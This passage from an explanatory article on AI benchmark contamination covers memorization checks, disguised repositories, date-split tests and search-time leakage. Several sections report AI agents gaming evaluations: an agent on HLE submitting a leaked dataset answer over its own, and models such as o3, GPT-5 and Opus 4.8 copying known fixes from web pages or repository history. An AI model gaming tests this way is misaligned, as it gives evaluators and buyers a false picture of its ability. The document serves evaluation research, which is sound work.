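Wu and colleagues' own method, BenchChecker, needs only the model's text output and the public history of the code. It begins by checking whether the model trained on the repository at all. The software picks out code snippets that recur in the repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from what precedes it. It shows the model the beginning of each snippet and counts how often the model produces the rare word. If the model would guess correctly with probability $P_0$ on a repository it had never seen, the probability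 of $k$ or more correct answers out of $n$ by luck is

$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

For example, with 50 snippets and a 10% chance of guessing each one correctly, ten or more correct answers would occur by luck only about 2.5% of the time. The actual method also gives more weight to rarer words.

BenchChecker then checks the repository as it stood at the model's training cutoff, the date after which the developer collected no more data, and counts the task as contaminated if the fix was still there. On the three open models, this gave AUCs of about 0.9 on most of the benchmarks, with false alarms on at most 10% of clean tasks. For a closed model, the result remains an inference from the presence of the repository. It also shows only that the model probably trained on the fix, not that the model used it.

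### Asking the model to recall an item

Testers can also hide part of an item and ask the model for it. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the gold patch and the hidden tests. It had 15 turns to get the tested model to produce details that GPT-5 had not supplied, and could change its approach after each turn. Another model judged how much new information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

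All three models recalled parts of some tasks in detail that is hard to explain as good guessing. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change for a Django login bug from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment that an Astropy fix had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, returned details of the task description, the corrected code and the line numbers of the change.

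OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall, so its results prove exposure but don't measure how much it inflated the scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure recall in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts divided each issue into pieces and revealed them one at a time, from general to specific, to a model with no access to the code. After each piece, they checked whether the model had named anything it had not yet been shown. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and on more than 18% the model recalled part of the actual patch or tests. The 65% figure is less reliable because it includes tasks where the model named only the right file or function, which a programmer can sometimes guess from the issue.

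Testers need a baseline to judge whether a model's correct guesses show that it has seen the test. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models could name the faulty file from the issue text alone. Song's *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that they were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from other repositories. The second figure suggests that much of the success on SWE-bench comes from ordinary inference or broad knowledge of code. Both figures are maxima, so the 23-point gap does not estimate the average effect. The gap could also reflect either memory of the tasks or familiarity with the 12 famous projects they come from.

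A model that can recite an answer when pressed may still solve the problem by reasoning during a test. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench tasks, five times each in separate sessions, on the theory that remembered answers will be identical and reasoned ones will vary. On two Django tasks, the model wrote the same patch all five times, in under six seconds and without analysis. On the Astropy task that Opus 4.5 had recalled for OpenAI, Opus 4.6 analysed the problem each time and wrote varying patches that did not much resemble the original.

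This is only a hint, because the sample is tiny and the two models are different versions. The two Django fixes are also very short, so a model that had worked them out might write the same few characters every time. A matching patch could also come from the issue text rather than from memory. Song cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues (2024), which found that the issue or its comments already contained the solution for 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches.

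### Writing a parallel test

Testers can also write new items of the same kind and compare the scores, instead of looking for traces of old items. The best-known example is GSM1k, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024). The researchers had people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and the share of problems that human solvers got right, and they kept the new problems private.

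A model that had learned school arithmetic should score about the same on both sets. In the first version of the paper, some models scored up to 13 points lower on the new problems, but a later revision put the largest drop at 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, although the relationship was loose.

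A new test can be harder than the old one by accident, and then every model's score will fall, as in the ImageNet experiment that Koyejo cites. But the leading models scored about the same on both tests, so the GSM1k problems were probably not much harder. That leaves contamination as a likely reason for the other models' lower scores.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. All the models they tested did worse when the numbers changed. Memorization of the original problems could explain the drop, but so could fragile reasoning, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

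Parallel tests are expensive, and they stay uncontaminated only while nobody publishes the items or trains on them. Parallel tests for software are even harder to build, because someone has to find real bugs in real projects and set up a working test environment for each.

### Splitting items by date

Software projects produce new bugs all the time, so testers can use tasks newer than the model. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automatically collects resolved issues from public Python projects, works out how to install each project, and checks that the project's own fix passes the tests. It records the date of every task, and its leaderboard marks any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. Every model runs five times with the same simple scaffold, so differences in tools do not affect the comparison.

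Several open models scored much lower on tasks from March and April 2025 than on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks from March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

The two sets also differ in quality, so these gaps do not measure contamination. Human engineers reviewed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Badertdinov and colleagues checked theirs automatically. They acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score.

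Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 removes most of this problem, because both have scores on the same two tests. The March version gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost 0.6 on the new tasks. This is the expected result if the March version was merely trained on more of the old benchmark. However, scores on the new tasks vary enough between runs that they could hide a real improvement of two or three points.

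Recent test items may also have appeared in the training data. Wu and colleagues ran the repository stage of BenchChecker on RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, using 580 repositories from the last three months of 2023. These were newer than the reported training cutoffs of the three models tested, with minimal overlap. BenchChecker still found signs of memorization in 68 to 82 of the repositories, depending on the model, a share the paper rounds to about 15%.

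One flagged repository collects several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. Programmers copy old code into new repositories, so a repository can be years newer than its contents.

The true share is probably lower than 15%. The counts are 12% to 14% of the 580, and a test at the 5% level can raise up to 29 false alarms in a set of that size. The flags also apply to whole repositories, so they do not show that a model had seen the line it was asked to complete. For a bug-fixing test, the date of the fix matters more than the date of the surrounding code, and a fix for a new bug is less likely to have an old copy. Even so, using test material newer than the model should reduce contamination but does not guarantee that there is none.

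### Disguising the repository

Chen and colleagues kept the old tasks and disguised the code. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, gives a model the same bug in a repository that behaves identically but looks different. It applies four changes:

1. A language model rewrites the issue in other words, and another model checks that no requirement has disappeared.
2. The system replaces the project's own names for files, functions and classes. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, can become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` becomes `Ledger` wherever else it occurs. A translator between the model and the real repository converts names in both directions, so the underlying code does not change.
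3. The system puts functions and classes within a file in a new order, while respecting any that must come before others.
4. A model rewrites the code near the bug so that it does the same thing in a different form, with the bug still in it.

The third and fourth changes alter the code itself, but only in files that the gold patch touches. Before using an altered repository, the researchers ran the project's tests on it. Tests that had passed before still had to pass, and the tests for the bug still had to fail. They also made three altered versions of each task and averaged the results.

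Three models took the whole of SWE-bench Verified with each change separately and then with all four together:

| Version of the tasks | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Nearby code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
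| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four changes, the scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its result is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

Rewording the issue made almost no difference, so a test that only paraphrases the question would have detected almost no contamination in these models. Replacing the names caused most of the drop in scores, and all of it for DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

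The models also worked longer on the disguised tasks. Over 80% of the extra steps went into searching, reading and trying out the code, and few into editing it. In one Django task, the model took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and it wrote the same patch both times. It could evidently solve the problem without the familiar names, but it took much longer to find the right place in the code.

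These falls do not yet prove that the models relied on memory, because the disguise might simply make the tasks harder. `LedgerSuite` is a less informative name than `QuerySet` for a collection of database queries, and a human newcomer might struggle with it too. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the same disguise to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench that are newer than GPT-5.4-mini. If $d$ is the fall caused by added difficulty and $m$ the fall caused by the loss of memory, then

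$$\text{fall on old tasks}=d+m\qquad\qquad\text{fall on new tasks}=d$$

because the model cannot have memorized tasks that did not exist when it was trained. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of the new tasks with the original code and 17.27% with the disguise, so $d$ appears to be zero. On this reasoning, the whole 11.2-point fall on the old tasks comes from memory.

The control covers one model and few tasks, and the model's low starting score limits what the control can detect. On the disguised old tasks, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. It solved the equivalent of 19 of the new tasks, so the same proportional loss would be fewer than five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of steps is more informative because a low score does not restrict it. GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more steps on the old tasks when they were disguised, but only 8% more on the new ones. This supports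 the conclusion that the disguise itself adds little difficulty.

The experiment does not show whether the models remembered specific fixes or drew on general knowledge of Django, because the new names make both harder to use. An experienced Django programmer would have that general knowledge, and an employer would value it. A company that wants an agent to work on Django itself should therefore care about the original score, while a company with a private codebase should expect something closer to the disguised score, because the model will not know the names used in that codebase.

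### How much of a score comes from memory

A few stray copies may matter less than the evidence of recall suggests, because models forget. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues put benchmark items into the training data of small models with up to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They varied model size, the amount of other data and the number of times each item appeared, up to 144.

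The Chinchilla rule, from earlier research, gives an efficient amount of training data for a model's size. Bordt and colleagues found that even modest contamination raised the scores of models trained on that amount. Models trained on more than five times that amount could forget test items that had appeared 144 times in their training data. Developers now often train well beyond the Chinchilla amount, and the researchers estimated that Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, had forgotten the data from the beginning of its training.

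This weakens the assumption that any leaked item spoils a test. But forgetting takes time, so models may still remember items that appear near the end of training. Popular repositories are also copied all over the web, so a model can encounter them throughout training. OpenAI showed that leading models remember some SWE-bench tasks in detail.

Some benchmarks show few signs of contamination. OpenAI put SWE-bench Pro through the same 15-turn procedure and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could produce a complete gold patch. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) checked a set of coding tasks from repositories whose licences make AI developers less likely to train on them. It measured the overlap between each successful solution and the reference solution by dividing the number of added lines they shared by the number of distinct added lines across both. A verbatim copy would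 score 1. The averages were about 0.1 on test-writing tasks. On refactoring (reorganizing code without changing its behaviour), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35.

Raghavendra and colleagues found no clear evidence of memorization, but they note that this does not prove there was none. The refactoring figures are less reassuring than they look, because a score of 0.51 means that two equally long patches share about two-thirds of their lines. That much overlap may be normal for refactoring, where the task often prescribes the new structure, but the researchers had no scores from tasks known to be clean for comparison.

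Wu and colleagues explain why such comparisons can mislead in both directions. A model can produce the same patch by reasoning from the issue, or remember the idea of a fix and write it differently.

Wu and colleagues also offer the best evidence that memory has become less important. They removed the tasks that BenchChecker flagged from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the published results. The score of the best GPT-4 submission fell by 42.5% of its original value, while the score of the best submission using Doubao-Seed, a ByteDance model from May 2025, fell by only 5.2%. They conclude that newer models are better at solving problems they have not seen.

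That conclusion is probably right, but it does not follow that newer models get less help from memory on the tasks they would otherwise fail. A model that honestly solves three-quarters of the tasks has few failures left for memory to turn into passes. The flagged tasks were also easier on average, according to the benchmark's estimates of how long each would take a person. Wu and colleagues published enough detail to allow for both effects. One can take a model's success rate on unflagged tasks of each length, calculate from it how many flagged tasks the model should have solved, and compare this with how many it did solve:

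| | GPT-4 | Doubao-Seed | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on all 500 tasks | 22.4% | 78.8% | 71.8% |
| Score on unflagged tasks | 12.9% | 74.7% | 64.4% |
| Expected score on flagged tasks | 15.7% | 79.1% | 69.1% |
| Actual score on flagged tasks | 25.8% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| Share of expected failures that became passes | 12% | 9% | 19% |

The last row gives estimates of $r$ from the formula for a contaminated score, and they show no clear decline. These estimates are rough because each model has only 130 to 175 unflagged tasks, and Doubao-Seed's advantage of about two points on the flagged tasks could easily be due to chance. The unflagged tasks may also be harder in ways that the time estimates miss, because they are the ones whose fixes programmers later removed or rewrote.

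For a decision about absolute ability, the change in points matters more than $r$. Memorization seems to have added about 10 points to GPT-4's score on the flagged tasks, a large part of its 25.8%. If it added 2 points to Doubao-Seed's score, that would not change the answer to whether the model can fix most bugs of this kind, but it would more seriously mislead someone who counts the remaining failures to measure how far models still have to go.

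### Training on similar tasks

A developer can remove every test item from the training data and still raise the score by training on thousands of similar tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this kind of training from contamination and does not treat it as misconduct. A developer who knows that customers will ask for help with mathematics has good reason to include many worked problems in the training data.

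"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared more than 50 open models released before and after November 2023. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and about 17 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on the relevant kind of task and retested them all. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared. The most likely explanation is that the newer models had already been trained more on these kinds of tasks.

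Models trained with more computation still scored higher after the heavy practice, so the practice did not generally hide real differences between models by bringing them all to the same level.

In another of their experiments, the newer models had no clear advantage on two other benchmarks when the researchers scored each possible answer by its probability. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's lettered multiple-choice format, the newer models outperformed the older ones, so part of what they had learned was how to answer questions in that format.

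None of the usual checks for contamination will detect training on problems similar to the test's, because the training data contain no test items to find or recall. A parallel test like GSM1k does not help either, because practice with school arithmetic improves the score on the new problems as much as on the old ones. The same will happen with software repairs. Badertdinov and colleagues published more than 21,000 tasks in the style of SWE-bench so that developers could train agents on them, and a model trained on these should do better even on bugs that nobody has reported yet.

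Whether such a gain counts as ability depends on what someone wants to infer from the score. A company buying an agent to repair Python projects has no reason to discount the gain, because the company gets the full benefit of the practice. Someone using GSM8K to track general reasoning from year to year should discount it, because a 17-point rise may mostly reflect a change in what developers train on.

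When a test checks whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, the score after practice is more relevant than the score before it. A model that hasn't practised a dangerous task may fail a test that it would pass after a little additional training, which anyone with the model's weights can provide. Its low score could therefore make it look safer than it is.

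## Answers found while the test is being taken

A model that never trained on a test can still copy the answers if it has web access while taking it. This is called search-time contamination. A training cutoff before the test's release doesn't prevent this, because the model can find a copy posted later. The same model stops copying once testers remove its search tool. The problem usually arises when testers give a system with search a closed-book test, which was written for models that answer from their own knowledge.

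### Copies of the test on the web

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on three closed-book tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The researchers ran three search agents from Perplexity and recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if any address belonged to Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets, and contained the name of the test.

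The agents retrieved pages containing benchmark answers for about 3.4% of the questions on HLE, 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face are behind an access gate, but other users had uploaded open copies, some with the canary string removed. In one run on HLE, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the answer in the dataset, and submitted the one from the dataset.

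Two of the agents did at least 10 points better on the contaminated HLE questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is much better evidence that the copies had helped.

The effect on the whole score is much smaller. If $c$ is the share of contaminated questions, $a_{\text{leak}}$ the accuracy on them with the leak, and $a_{\text{clean}}$ the accuracy the same system would have on the same questions without it, then

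$$\text{inflation}=c\,(a_{\text{leak}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

For HLE, the estimated inflation is 0.034 × 15, or about half a point, if the 15% is in percentage points. It could be at most 3.4 points, if the agents had copied every one of those answers and would otherwise have got them all wrong. Half a point doesn't matter for judging whether a system can answer expert questions in general, but it matters a little more for rankings, since Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini on HLE by only 2.2 points.

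The half-point covers only pages on one website that have the test's name in their address. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, so later pages had been raising them. Some of those pages may be copies or discussions of the questions, but others may be ordinary new research. Scores with the date limit were still well above those without search, so the agents also gained from material older than the test.

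Search agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that these agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, a ranking of search agents would slightly favour Perplexity's agents for a reason that has little to do with how well they research a question.

### Three grades of leakage

A page about a test does not always contain the answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three grades of leakage:

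- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include addresses that point to the test or to sites where people study for the exam. The researchers detect it by matching the addresses against a list of patterns.
- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page with the wording of the question, or the article it came from, but no answer. They detect it by finding the longest run of text that the page and the question share.
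- Explicit answer leakage: the page has both the question and the answer. A language model reads the page and decides whether it does. On one benchmark that people had also labelled, this judge found 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

Researchers ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose every search and page visit they could inspect, on six medical benchmarks. The pages it found helped consistently only when they stated the answer explicitly. On MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, the agent opened a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. It got 95% of these right, compared with 85% of the others.

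If the agent would have got 85% of the leaked questions right without the leak, the leak raised its score on the whole test by 0.24 × 10, or about 2.5 points. If we instead assume 72%, its score on the whole test with search turned off, the increase is about 5.4 points. Neither estimate is exact, because the leaked questions may have been harder or easier than average.

The paper's headline figure, an inflation of up to 4% on 149 medical questions from HLE, has weaker support. It appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on those with no suspicious addresses in the search results (20.78%). The two scores cover different sets of questions, and on two of the other benchmarks the agent did worse when suspicious addresses turned up. Wang and colleagues found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions. Even if the agent would have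 failed all three without the leaked answers, those leaks added only 2 points.

Frequent leakage can also have very little effect on scores. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all the questions without copying. Valyu, an agent that seems to search mostly curated sources such as the medical literature index PubMed, had no leaks on the same questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A list of trusted sources therefore has to suit the test.

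### Fixes copied from a project's later history

Coding benchmarks made from old bugs are especially vulnerable to agents finding the answers during the test, because newer versions of each project on the web contain the fixes. The agent's own copy of the project may also contain a fix if the testers left in the record of later changes.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task using information that the testers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. The term also covers leaks that don't involve web access. In one case, agents found the secret string that proves success on a hacking task because someone had accidentally left it in a settings file.

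CAISI's *Background* uses the evaluator's intent as the standard, regardless of what the model understood about the rules. This suits a question about measurement, because a copied fix is equally weak evidence of the agent's repair skills whether or not anyone had forbidden copying. The page also says that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

To find such cases, CAISI had AI reviewers check the records of its past runs for a list of known ways to cheat, and people then checked each success. On Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had solved tasks using solutions that competitors or organisers had posted online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had twice read a newer version of the code. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that cheating succeeded in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records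 and at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench records. The models tested were from 2025 and earlier.

The rates are far higher for some newer models. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes tests at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. Cursor then removed the later history, blocked most web access and reran the test. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

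Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points with the block in place. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model could not have solved any of the tasks where it retrieved the fix, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks itself. The number of copied answers therefore greatly overstates how much copying raises a score. The 14-point drop may also overstate the effect, because the block cut off documentation that a programmer would normally read.

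OpenAI's audit of the benchmark implies an effective ceiling of about 76%. The original score of 87.1% is well above that ceiling, while 73.0% is below it. Copying is a plausible explanation for the higher score, because a copied fix passes even the overly strict tests.

Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages:

| Model and reasoning setting | Open access | Restricted access | Fall in points |
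|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 scores about 3 points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access but more than 4 points lower with restricted access, so restricting access would reverse the choice of a buyer comparing the two. Opus 4.8 scores 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access but only 6.0 points higher with restricted access. About three-fifths of the apparent improvement disappears, even though both models took the same test under the same conditions each time.

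Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it promotes its own benchmark built from private code. But its own model's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the results more credible. Jain warns that the size of the gaps depends on the prompt, and that models tried to copy more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a separate audit by the startup Datacurve, which found that about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes on SWE-bench Pro used the fix from the stored history. The share was about 18% for Opus 4.7 and zero for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Yet Opus 4.6's score on the same benchmark fell by less than a point when Cursor blocked access to the history and the web. Perhaps the model could have solved nearly all of those tasks without copying, or perhaps it behaved differently in the two set-ups.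 Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model, relied on a language model to judge them, and was launching a rival benchmark.

Testers have responded in different ways, so two scores under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified with no network access and deletes all history after the original issue. For its runs of SWE-bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hid the history and blocked GitHub, which hosts most of the projects. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that stronger models may find ways around these measures.

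Copying can sometimes be detected from the scores. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside that gained about 20% on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend, while its results on other benchmarks did not rise. The team became suspicious, read the runs and found that the model had been copying fixes from the history, though a slower rise would have been harder to notice.

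### Searching to confirm a guess

A search agent can also do well on a search test without discovering much. BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions, is supposed to require persistent browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of its questions without tools when given four attempts at each. With a search tool, such a model can guess the answer from memory and then look for a page that confirms it. In a controlled version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents, more than half of the models' queries started from information the models had produced themselves.

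A model with broad knowledge of the world can guess well on questions it has never seen. Because no question or answer has to leak, checks for contamination will find nothing. The score then combines what the model knows with how well it searches.

The researchers also removed every document that supported the correct answer and left the search tool running. Six models averaged 26.1% without search and only 6.2% with it. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as evidence that agents rely on search to confirm their guesses and do worse when it can't. But the searchable collection still contained misleading documents, and an agent that abandons a guess after finding no support for it may just be careful.

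People wrote 335 questions for the new benchmark, each depending on a fact from the previous 90 days. The facts come from obscure events that models are unlikely to have learned about, such as minor sports results and newly disclosed software flaws. Checkers discarded any question that could be answered from older pages alone. Without search, every model scored below 2%.

With search, the 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drops as roughly 25 to 40 points, but in its table they range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with nine of the 11 above 25. The new questions do not seem to be harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions in similar amounts of time. The models most likely scored lower because they could no longer rely on prior knowledge.

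The evidence about rankings is weaker. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark is 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese-language counterpart. The paper concludes that BrowseComp no longer reliably predicts performance, but much of the change comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which rises from last place to sixth. The published scores of the other ten models have a rank correlation of about 0.92. BrowseComp is therefore still reasonably useful for choosing between most of these agents, but much less useful for predicting how often an agent will succeed on questions about recent events.

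### When finding the answer is the job

People deploy search agents to find answers, so penalising an agent for finding one may seem unreasonable. Adams and colleagues call web search a vital ability for agents and argue that blocking it would make a test less like real use. Jain accepts that broad access to a project's history can be legitimate in some tests.

How much weight this objection deserves depends on whether the problems behind the decision already have published answers. Some do. A company may run into a bug in an open-source library that the library's developers fixed last month, and the best response is to look up the fix. The company's own private code has no such fix to find. Let $p$ be the share of a buyer's bugs that already have a published fix. Cursor's two SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus 4.8 then suggest a success rate of

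$$73.0\%+14.1\,p\ \text{points}$$

The benchmark consists entirely of solved bugs, so $p$ is 1 and the score is 87.1%. If only one in ten of a buyer's bugs has a published fix, the buyer should expect about 74.4%, assuming that its bugs are about as hard as the benchmark's. The restricted score is the better guide for this buyer, though it may be slightly low if the agent can read documentation when deployed.

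The same distinction can favour allowing web access when a test is used for a safety threshold. Gekker and colleagues describe a test of discovering software flaws, and blocking the web suits that test. But if the concern is that an unskilled person could use an agent to exploit well-known flaws, an agent that finds and follows a published walkthrough has shown the ability in question. Testing it without web access would make it look safer than it is.

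A doctor who asks a medical agent about a patient wants it to search the literature, but no exam website has an answer key for that patient's case. A good test for the doctor's purposes would therefore let the agent search but block copies of the test.

Some cases fall between copying and research. On one programming task, Adams and colleagues saw an agent find a similar program on its author's website and use it for inspiration. They did not want to dismiss this as cheating, since relating a new problem to one already solved is an important part of software engineering. An agent working on a company's private code could get the same kind of help, because the web has solutions to many similar problems even when it has none to the company's own.

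## When the ability that matters changes

A score is a poor measure of a system's ability when the system has memorised or copied answers. But even a score that measures an ability perfectly is of little use once the decision depends on a different ability.

Suppose a company has a private exam of 1,000 questions on law, accounting and business practice. No model has trained on the questions, no search tool can find them, the answer key has no mistakes, and the best models get about half the answers right. Three years ago the company used the exam to choose a system to answer staff questions, and it suited that purpose well. Now the company wants to know whether a system can finish a week of office work, such as drafting next year's budget. The system would have to collect figures from six departments, notice that two of them have counted the same cost, and redo the summary when a manager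 changes the format.

The exam is as sound as it ever was. But each question ends after one answer, whereas a week of work has many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Suppose a job has $n$ steps, the system gets each step right with probability $p$, and it notices and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes. If one unrepaired mistake ruins the job, the probability of success is

$$P=\big[1-(1-p)(1-c)\big]^{n}$$

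If a job takes 40 steps and a system gets each one right with probability $p = 0.95$, a system that never notices its mistakes succeeds 13% of the time, and one that repairs four in five of them succeeds 67% of the time. Real jobs can often succeed despite some uncorrected mistakes. Both systems could still know the same facts and score 50% on the exam, because systems can't find and correct their own mistakes during it.

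### What counts as construct drift

In construct drift, the gap between the ability a test measures and the ability a decision depends on grows. This can happen because people start using systems for something new, as the company did. It can also happen while the use stays the same, if training improves the tested ability faster than the one people need. In both cases the test becomes less useful, and this can happen at any score.

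Some tests never measured what their users wanted. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not have predicted how well it handles large numbers, even on the day of the contest.

Machine-learning engineers use a similar term, "concept drift", for a change in the correct answers. After an election, for example, the question of who is prime minister may have a new answer, and updating the answer key fixes a test that includes it. A new key wouldn't fix the company's exam, because all the answers are still correct.

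A test can also stop being useful because nobody needs the task done anymore. A retailer that stops printing catalogues can drop its test of how well a system lays them out and lose nothing. Construct drift is more dangerous because people still have a decision to make, and the old score still looks relevant to it.

### From exam questions to agentic tasks

The best-known tests have moved from single answers to agentic tasks, which a system does over many steps with tools:

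| Year | Test | What the system does | How graders score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions across many subjects | Match with the answer key |
| 2023 | GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | Match with the answer key |
| 2023 | SWE-bench | Repairs a bug in a code repository | The project's own software tests |
| 2025 | GDPval | Produces a document, spreadsheet or other piece of professional work | Experts compare it with a professional's work |
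| 2025 | Remote Labor Index | Completes a freelance project | People compare it with the freelancer's work |

Developers gave more than one reason for this move. According to Bean and colleagues, standard benchmarks were quickly becoming saturated, and researchers were turning to general-purpose abilities. Harder exams such as GPQA would have been enough to address saturation, but the makers of agentic tests also wanted to measure something else. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) contrast their benchmark with academic-style tests that focus on difficult reasoning. They wanted early evidence of AI's economic effects, since data on adoption and growth can lag years behind a technology.

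Critics outside the laboratories had similar complaints. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks. One recurring criticism was that testers run a model once, in isolation, although people now use models alongside other people and software. The review also lists several provisions of the EU's AI Act that rely on benchmarks. Lawmakers revise laws more slowly than companies find new uses for AI, so a regulator could still rely on an exam-style benchmark after the risk has moved to agents.

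To tell how far a test has drifted, we need to know what it originally measured, and test makers often leave this unclear. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Only about half the papers offered any evidence of validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

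These figures describe benchmarks at publication, so they cannot show whether any gap grew afterwards. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the ones buyers rely on most. But if a paper never states what its test is for, readers have no baseline for judging whether the gap has grown.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

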